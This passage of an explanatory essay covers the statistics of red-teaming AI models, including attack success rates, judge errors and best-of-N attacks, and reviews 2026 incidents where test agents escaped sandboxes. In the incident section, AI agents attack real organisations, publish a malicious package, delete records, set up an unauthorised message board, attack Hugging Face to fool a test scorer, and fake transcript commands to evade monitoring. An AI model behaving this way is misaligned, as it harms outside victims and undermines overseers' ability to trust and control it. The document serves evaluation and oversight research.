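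The odds also depend heavily on which rate the firm considers acceptable, and no test can determine what that rate should be. If the unsafe rate is 1% and the acceptable rate is 0.9%, a clean result favours the acceptable system by only 1.7 to 1. If the acceptable rate is zero, the same result favours it by 186 to 1. Kaur had to assume the harm rates because published estimates are sparse, and concedes that the exact percentages are less robust than the general pattern. That pattern is convincing: a few hundred prompts can give useful evidence about a harm that occurs 1% of the time, but hardly any about one that occurs 0.01% of the time.

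How strong the evidence needs to be depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If the firm starts from even odds and thinks that deploying an unsafe assistant would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, it should deploy only if the evidence favours the acceptable system by at least 100 to 1. Under Kaur's assumptions, that takes 915 clean trials for an unsafe rate of 1%, 9,204 for 0.1% and 92,097 for 0.01%.

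Comparing two releases takes more trials than judging one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, a team needs about 3,679 prompts for each release. Kaur calculated that eight public test suites, with 250 to 2,100 prompts each, would give a team a 15% to 59% chance of detecting the same fall. A team that finds no significant difference between two releases may therefore have missed a halving of the harm rate.

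### What a single failure proves

If one email makes the assistant leak a contract and a second team reproduces the leak, the 519 emails that failed don't weaken the finding that the assistant can leak contracts. The main remaining doubt is whether the teams made a mistake. If they had a 5% chance of mistakenly confirming a leak from an assistant that can't leak contracts, a confirmed leak would be up to 20 times as likely from an assistant that can.

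The same leak is poor evidence of how often the attack works. One success in 520 independent trials is compatible with a success rate anywhere from 0.005% to 1.1% (a two-sided 95% interval). Readers can't calculate even this range if the red team doesn't report the number of attempts.

### Tests that break everything

For adaptive attacks, the relevant rate is how often a whole campaign succeeds. Kaur replaces the two harm rates with the chance that a campaign breaks an unsafe system and the chance that it breaks an acceptable one. The examples below use illustrative numbers, not measurements of real attackers.

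Suppose a team breaks unsafe systems 90% of the time and acceptable ones 10% of the time. If it fails to break the office assistant, the evidence favours an acceptable system by 0.9/0.1, or 9 to 1. A fixed test would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence at an unsafe rate of 0.1%.

Now suppose the team breaks acceptable systems 85% of the time. Its failure to break a system would favour the system being acceptable by only 0.15/0.1, or 1.5 to 1. Even five independent failures would provide less evidence than one failure by the first team. If it broke both kinds of system 90% of the time, neither its successes nor its failures would help to tell them apart. For instance, a red team that could rewrite the assistant's permissions might get a contract out of almost any assistant. The firm might still want to fix the fault, but the attack success rate wouldn't help it choose between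 products.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 includes a real case with a similar problem. Gray Swan's automated attacker, called Shade, made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. With extended reasoning on and no safeguards against prompt injection, the results for three models were:

| Model | First attacker: scenarios broken | First attacker: attempts that worked | Stronger attacker: scenarios broken | Stronger attacker: attempts that worked |
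|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 31 of 40 | 9.26% | 38 of 40 | 56.87% |
| Opus 5 | 27 of 40 | 2.68% | 40 of 40 | 90.93% |
| Sonnet 5 | 7 of 40 | 0.3% | 36 of 40 | 19.47% |

The stronger attacker broke nearly every scenario on all three models, so the number of broken scenarios hardly distinguishes them, though the share of successful attempts still does. The stronger attacker also reversed the ranking of Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, so a firm that chose between them using the first attacker's results might have chosen differently after seeing the stronger attacker's.

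A safety filter passed many of Fable 5.1's requests to the older Opus 4.8, and every successful attack on Fable 5.1 in these two tests was on a response from the older model. The results are therefore mostly about Opus 4.8, though they are still the relevant ones for a firm buying the deployed system. But the attacker trained on the same 40 scenarios used in the tests, and Anthropic points out that real attackers don't usually know their target so well or get so many attempts.

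Kaur's method requires a success rate for unsafe systems and another for acceptable ones, and both are hard to measure. Measuring the rate for unsafe systems requires a positive control. If the team finds the planted fault in nine of ten copies, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 56% to almost 100%. If the detection rate were 56% and the rate for acceptable systems were 10%, a clean result would favour an acceptable assistant by 2 to 1, instead of the 9 to 1 implied by a 90% detection rate. The evidence would be even weaker if the model behaved better when it recognised a test. The rate for acceptable systems is harder to measure because the team first has to know that a system is acceptable.

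### What counts as one trial

An expert who sends the assistant 100 emails, each based on how it handled the last, has run one trial. If the expert started with the wrong idea about the assistant's weakness, all 100 emails may repeat that mistake. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse the method in their own favour by counting the emails as 100 trials. A second trial requires starting again with a different operator or random seed and no shared information.

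Fixed prompts can have the same problem. Test writers often produce many versions of one request, and an assistant that ignores one version will probably ignore the others. If families contain m prompts on average, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same family, statisticians estimate the effective number of prompts as

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

For 520 prompts in families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1, this is 520/3.4, or about 153. The 520 prompts therefore provide roughly as much information as 153 independent prompts would.

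The 153 is only a rough guide. Putting it into the formula for the upper bound would give 1.9%, but Kaur advises against this and recommends a model that allows each family its own failure rate. One such model, the beta-binomial, gives about 1.2% for the same families and correlation. The firm should still use a bound about twice the original 0.57%.

In Anthropic's browser tests with auto mode on, no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 110 scenarios with ten attempts each. The upper bound on the attack success rate depends on whether attempts or scenarios are counted. It is 0.27% per attempt if all 1,100 attempts are treated as independent, and 2.7% for the share of scenarios in which at least one of ten attempts would work.

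The results without safeguards suggest that the attempts weren't independent. Of the 1,100 attempts, 29 succeeded, all in 10 scenarios. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, those successes would have been spread over about 26 scenarios. The scenario bound is therefore safer to use. Neither bound covers newly written attacks, because the red teamers had developed the tested attacks against an older model.

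Kaur's example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 shows how mixing prompts and responses can obscure the failure rate. Anthropic tested 328 prompts and found a harmful response to four of them, or 1.2%, with a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But it had collected five responses to each prompt. If one harmful response was enough for a prompt to count, between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 responses were harmful, a rate between 0.24% and 1.2%. Users receive responses, so they would care about the rate per response, which readers can't work out from the card.

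### How many attempts each goal gets

Chouldechova and colleagues criticised published scores of 89% for Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG, two methods of attacking Llama 2, a model from 2023. For each request, Generation Exploitation collected 392 responses, eight at each of 49 settings for the model's random choices. GCG took 500 steps to refine a string of characters to add to the request, then collected one response.

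An attack with a 1% chance of success per response has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 responses. A fairer comparison would also have given GCG 392 responses, using strings from different steps.

Chouldechova and colleagues then tested whether the settings themselves made a difference by collecting 49 responses to each of 100 requests under every setting. About 20% of individual responses from the larger of the two chat models they tested succeeded under most settings. But the share of requests with at least one success rose as the responses became more random. The extra randomness made some requests less likely to succeed but gave a small chance to others that had almost never worked. A request with a 5% chance of success per response has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 49 responses.

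They also compared elaborate attacks with simple repetition. They sent each of 160 unaltered requests to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times, with its replies set to be very random, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 elaborate methods had a published success rate of 88% on that model. The two studies used different judges, so these figures aren't directly comparable. Still, anyone who presents a new attack should show that it beats simple repetition with the same number of attempts.

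These percentages don't apply to today's models, which are much harder to attack, but success rates still rise with more attempts. On a Gray Swan benchmark, Anthropic reports that attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with 15.

Giving every attack a single attempt doesn't solve the problem, because the attacks' ranking can change with more attempts. Imagine one attack that always works on 30% of goals and never on the rest, and another that has a 10% chance per attempt on every goal. With one attempt each, the first wins by 30% to 10%. With 15 attempts each, the first still scores 30%, but the second scores 79%. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) found such a reversal between two real attacks on GPT-4.1-mini by the fifteenth attempt.

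A team can estimate the effect of more attempts without making them all. Feng and colleagues assume that the chance of success varies from goal to goal according to a flexible statistical curve, called a beta distribution. They fit the curve to the results of n attempts per goal and then predict the success rate after a larger number, N:

ASR(N) ≈ 1 − [1 − ASR(n)] × (n/N)^α

ASR(n) is the attack success rate after n attempts. The number α comes from the fitted curve and is low when many goals are very hard to reach. For example, if an attack has succeeded on 60% of goals after 100 attempts and α is 0.3, the formula predicts 80% after 1,000. In the paper's tests, predictions from 100 attempts to 1,000 were off by less than two percentage points on average, compared with 12 points for a simpler method. The formula works only for repeated use of the same attack, so it can't predict what a person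 with a new idea would achieve.

Counting a goal as met after any one success makes sense when an attacker needs only one contract. *The Great Pretender* (2026) also considers a rule that requires every attempt to succeed. If an attack has a 50% chance each time, five attempts give a success rate of 97% under the first rule and 3% under the second. The second rule measures how reliable an attack is, so a low score under it does not show that the firm is safe.

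### Correcting for the judge

If α is now the true success rate, t is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts, the measured rate will on average be

t × α + f × (1 − α)

This formula gives the scores of 46% and 60% in Chouldechova and colleagues' example of two systems with a true rate of 50%. On the first system, the judge could count 76% of real successes and 16% of failures as successes, which gives 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 46%. On the second, it could count 90% of real successes and 30% of failures as successes, which gives 60%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both systems, so publishing its overall accuracy would not reveal the problem.

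A team that knows both error rates can calculate the true rate by subtracting f from the measured rate and dividing by t − f. For the first system, (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 gives the true rate of 50%. The team has to measure the error rates separately for each system and type of attack, because these rates can differ.

When successes are rare, false alarms can outnumber them. If the true success rate on the first system were 1%, the judge would report about 17%, and nearly all the reported successes would be false alarms. Missed successes matter more for a clean result. If the judge detects only 76% of real leaks, finding none in 520 trials gives an upper bound on the leak rate of about 0.76% instead of 0.57%.

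Changing the judge can change which system looks safer. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which attack success rates were 24% against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet under one judge, but 64% and 36% under another.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports 6,642 human verdicts on responses from four open models. An automated judge had flagged all of these responses as harmful, but people agreed about only 1,437 of them, or 22%. On a balanced set of harmful and harmless responses, four other judges were on average only slightly better than chance.

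The study makes judges look worse than they would on ordinary test results, because it left out every response the first judge considered safe. Most of those would have been plain refusals that any judge could recognise. The judges were also fairly old. But the flagged responses are the ones counted in an attack success rate, so the study is good evidence that a team should check a sample of them by hand.

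More attempts make false alarms more damaging. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, and its mistakes are independent. With 392 responses per goal, it would report a success for 98% of goals against a system that never responded harmfully. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that an attack making up to 10,000 attempts per request benefited especially from such mistakes. It recommends requiring several flagged responses before counting a goal as met. For the office assistant, searching the mail server's log would be better than requiring several flagged responses, because one contract sent outside the firm is already a leak.

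### From test prompts to real use

These calculations apply only to the kinds of prompts in the test. If the red team's 520 emails all imitate suppliers, even a perfect result gives no upper bound for emails that imitate the firm's lawyers. The firm needs some other reason to think the assistant would treat the two alike.

Kaur compared two public sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries from the LMSYS-Chat-1M collection. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries, both on a measure based on shared words (average similarity of 0.18 versus 0.057) and on one based on meaning (0.19 versus 0.055).

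This is weaker evidence against the tests than it may seem, because a set of harmful requests should differ from ordinary conversation and could still resemble what real attackers send. Kaur makes the same point and knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare the tests with. The comparison with ordinary conversation does show that a failure rate on AdvBench is a poor estimate of how often ordinary users will encounter the same failure.

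### What a report should state

Kaur proposes a 22-entry template for reporting a clean result, to be completed separately for each type of harm. Evaluators already have the information for most of the entries. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from AI developers and found only one result reported with both the exact number of harmful outcomes and the exact number of trials. No result was reported with the correlation between related prompts.

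Chouldechova and colleagues' concerns add two items, the number of attempts per goal and the judge's errors on each system. For the office assistant, the most useful part of a report might look like this, with invented results:

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Harm and threat model | A contract reaches an outside address. The attacker can email staff but can't see the assistant's tool calls. |
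| Trials and failures | 520 emails in families of about 25, with one attempt each. No contract left the firm. |
| Upper bound | 0.57% if all the emails were independent, or about 1.2% with a correlation of 0.1 within families. |
| Judge | A search of the mail server's log, which found 19 of 20 leaks that the team had staged. |
| Ability to detect a fault | The same emails exposed a planted fault in 9 of 10 test copies and caused a leak in 1 of 10 copies believed to be sound. |
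| Coverage | Emails imitating suppliers, in English. The team did not test attachments or calendar invitations. |

The report needs a separate entry for campaigns by skilled teams, with the number of independent campaigns and the time each one took. For each successful campaign, it should also give the number of attempts before the first success and the results of any reruns.

The team should decide before the test which harm rate it needs to detect and what result would be good enough. Otherwise it can choose a standard that the assistant has already met. Kaur also wants the team to report when a harm is probably too rare to detect in any practical number of trials. If the firm can't tolerate even one leaked contract in 100,000 malicious emails, it would need almost 300,000 independent trials without a leak to show that the rate is below that limit. It would do better to block the assistant's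 account from sending files outside the firm and test that block directly.

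## Who can check the records, and what have later checks found?

The red team's report of 520 emails and no leaks is only as reliable as its counting and its test environment. Others can check both later only if the team kept its records and shares them. In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed old test records and found that its models had broken into real organisations without the company noticing.

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model acts as a hacker and tries to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a simulated network. They measure what a model can do with some of its safeguards off, so they aren't attacks on a deployed assistant. But checking the test afterward poses the same problem in both cases.

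### Anthropic's search through old runs

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. In six of the runs, Claude had gained access to real systems, across three organisations. Anthropic managed to contact two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the access.

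Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If Anthropic had kept only a random 1,000 runs to save space, the sample would have had about a 4% chance of containing any of the six.

Anthropic had all the runs, but its search still missed an incident because the AI agent doing the searching overlooked a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff discovered the gap in August while gathering transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The overlooked set contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the four known incidents and nothing else as severe. Finding the known incidents again suggests that the method can detect similar ones, but all four came from one evaluator's tests, and a different kind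 of incident might be harder to spot.

Anthropic also used the saved runs to revise its explanation. In July, it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The prompts had told the models that they had no internet access, and the models often wrote that the real systems were part of the simulation. Later, Anthropic restarted the models from points in the saved runs and changed the evidence they saw, which is the counterfactual replay that Solozobov recommends. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 had published a malicious package on PyPI, a public software library, and 15 real systems had run it. In the replays, clearer signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blames biased reasoning and recklessness, and says it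 shouldn't have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

The reruns weakened another encouraging result from July. When Anthropic restarted the newest of the three models from the saved run, it usually kept attacking. In the original run, the model had stopped its attack after realising that the target was real, which gave Anthropic "cautious optimism". That run was good evidence that the model could stop, but not that it usually would.

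Anthropic also tested its monitors on the saved runs. One new monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it concluded from the reasoning that the environment was simulated.

Outsiders can check only part of the evidence. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, but in July it withheld the others to protect the organisations involved. Anthropic later reported that Claude Opus 4.7 deleted records at the company it attacked, which the July account doesn't mention.

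### One evaluator, several disclosures

All four incidents happened in tests built by Irregular, a company that AI developers hire to test their models. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* focuses on a scenario whose fictional company happened to share its name with a real website. The test environment had internet access by mistake, and in a handful of runs a model attacked the real site. OpenAI (2026) says Irregular told it on 29 July that OpenAI models had done this too, and The Record reports a similar disclosure by Meta.

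Irregular says such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually hundreds of turns into a run. They were hard to notice because the log of a hacking test is full of attacks, nearly all of them permitted. These attacks differed in their target, so Anthropic's larger scan searched first for public internet addresses.

Irregular says the later disclosures all refer to the same underlying issue, which came from a single scenario. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's report, in which the three incidents came from three different scenarios and only one involved the matching name. As a critic told The Record, a shared root cause is not the same as a single incident.

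The cause determines which of Irregular's other customers need to recheck their results. If the fault was the name, only those who ran that scenario do. If it was the internet access, those whose tests used the same network settings need to as well.

### Reconstructing the Hugging Face attack

No single organisation had all the records of the attack on Hugging Face. When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it had a log of more than 17,000 events but did not know which model was responsible. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI detected suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

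*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's fuller timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Investigators recovered these actions from logs on an outside server that the agents had used, then matched them with Hugging Face's own logs. The total is a minimum because it includes only the actions they could recover.

Security researchers with no special access also found some of the agents' files in two public repositories. Their sponsored report in SC Media says they retrieved 510 of 544 files, uploaded over about eight and a half hours of a 108-hour campaign. The files showed what tools the agents had built, but not why. The researchers could not distinguish the toolkit from that of an attacker with much broader aims.

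The agents' messages and written reasoning gave better evidence of their motives. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying about 1,300 transcripts and the contents of a message board that the agents had set up without permission. Two of the investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

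The SC Media report described the attack as an attempt to get the answers to a test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible. The agents' reasoning showed that they knew the attack was out of scope and unethical but joined because they thought it would help the group, which a list of 17,600 actions could not have shown.

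The records had gaps, however. The investigators estimate that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, and they had to reconstruct when individual actions happened. Some agents had also learned to make a transcript show one command while they ran another. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained such fakes. All the fakes the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but subtler ones would have been harder to find.

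Wijk and colleagues also had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of it, although Sol was one of the two models behind the attack. They caught it making mistakes and could not rule out that it had misled them. They had no access to the other model, which was responsible for most of the activity, and couldn't restart it from saved points as Anthropic did with Claude. So their account of the agents' motives relies heavily on what the agents wrote, the kind of evidence that had misled Anthropic in July.

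Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI also set the scope, asking the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. But according to OpenAI's report, agents had been leaving one another messages since May. An alert on 27 June led staff to a message board, and they decided the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI therefore had a record of the problem two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Wijk and colleagues were not allowed to assess how OpenAI had handled these warnings.

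### A head start in the UK's cyber range

On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

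The institute also disclosed that it had set up the network incorrectly. The models should have had to break into the outward-facing systems first. Instead, they could reach protected internal systems from the start, though they still had no login credentials.

The 23 successes in 23 completed runs are good evidence that the models could take over the network once inside, but not that they could get in from outside. Without that disclosure, a reader would take them as evidence of both. If GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs were independent, its success rate on this network with this head start is at least 78% (one-sided 95% lower bound). The comparison with Sol still holds if Sol had the same head start. The institute has run no trials of the harder task of starting outside, but it plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

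The result would have other limits even without the mistake. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several, including that the institute had disabled the models' safeguards and that no person or AI was responding to the attack. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He adds that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, so the result is still concerning.

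### Who may inspect and who may publish

A company's own staff can see the most, and the company decides what to tell the public. Hired testers know their own environments, but they have customers to consider. Irregular, for example, says it timed its account to follow its customers' public comments. METR and Redwood took no payment for their investigation, but OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

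Two newer arrangements place outside assessors within the companies before anything has gone wrong. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

| Who checks | What they can see | Who controls publication |
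|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own staff | Its transcripts and models | Anthropic |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer 2026 | About 1,300 transcripts and the message board, but not the main model | OpenAI could redact anything non-public |
| METR at Anthropic, October 2026 | Employee-like access | Anthropic can't veto reports but can require narrow redactions |
| Four assessors at OpenAI, November 2026 | An agreed scope for each | The assessors publish, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

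There are good reasons for some secrecy, since full traces can expose private data and help other attackers. Companies also want to protect their research, and OpenAI removed some details of how it trained and used the main model in the Hugging Face attack.

The objection is that the company doing the redacting is also the one the findings might embarrass. Anthropic's first account was too favourable to its models, and correcting it took further work on the full transcripts. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the US. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training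 data.

The reasons for secrecy mostly concern what the public sees and are much weaker grounds for restricting a trusted investigator. An investigator with full access can at least say whether a redaction hides something important, as Wijk and colleagues did, while one limited to certain dates can't say what happened outside them. Anthropic's terms therefore look stronger than OpenAI's, provided that Anthropic's redactions are narrow.

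Both companies also rely on METR, so a problem that METR tends to miss could go undetected at both. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports a related criticism that the companies depend too heavily on a few little-known nonprofits instead of established security firms.

### What the rules require

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing, and to report serious incidents. These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to bring those models into compliance.

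The EU's voluntary code of practice is more specific. Developers who sign it agree to keep descriptions of their evaluations and results for at least ten years and incident records for at least five. They also agree to use independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions. But Anthropic could not have restarted its models from such descriptions, because they are not full traces.

The Act requires companies to keep automatic logs for at least six months from AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these systems, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying it to as late as December 2027. An ordinary office assistant would probably not count as high-risk. Six months can also be too short, since Anthropic did not find its January incident until August.

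US guidance is voluntary. In October 2026 the cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency and a centre at the Commerce Department published advice for companies that train or test highly capable agents. Johnson reports that the advice is to red-team controls before relying on them, use independent auditors, and not depend only on other AI systems for monitoring.

TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, points out two gaps in the NIST guidance. The guidance covers monitoring of the model, harness, host and network, but not of the accounts and access tokens a deployed agent uses to act. It also treats an action caused by prompt injection as instructed, so the action would not count as a loss of control. If a planted email made the office assistant leak a contract, the leak would not meet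 the guidance's definition of an incident.

The article also recommends keeping audit logs long enough for victims to use them, since victims may hear about an attack months later. In an example from an opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine, an OpenAI agent accessed non-public files on an Australian government portal on 18 June, but the agency responsible did not receive notice until 10 September, 84 days later.

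### Letting buyers find out later

A firm that pays for a red-team test may never learn that the test was faulty. Most contracts require the tester to report problems in that job, such as exposed data. They don't cover a fault in the test that the tester finds months later while working for someone else.

A commentary in SC Media proposes three additions to these contracts. The tester would keep a dated record of every run, including the harness version, network policy, targets and safeguards. The tester would also have to tell customers about any serious fault in an environment their runs had used, no matter whose test revealed it. Customers could then ask the tester to check which of their past runs the fault had affected, without learning anything confidential about other customers.

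Suppose the office assistant's 520 emails went through an outside tester's simulated mail server. Three months later, the tester discovers that the server was rejecting all outgoing mail during 200 of the runs, so no contract could have leaked whatever the assistant did. With a record of each run, the tester can identify those 200 and the firm can discard them. The remaining 320 runs, if independent, give an upper bound of 0.93% instead of 0.57%. Without the records, the firm would have to repeat the whole test or rely on a figure it knows may be wrong.

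These terms would cost little if the tester already kept good records, but the buyer would still depend on the tester to search them properly. Anthropic had a strong incentive to find all the affected runs and still missed a set of them in its first search. A buyer with a lot at stake should ask for its own copy of the run records, or for the right to have an independent auditor repeat the search. The contract also needs to say how long the tester must keep the logs, because nobody can search them after they are deleted.
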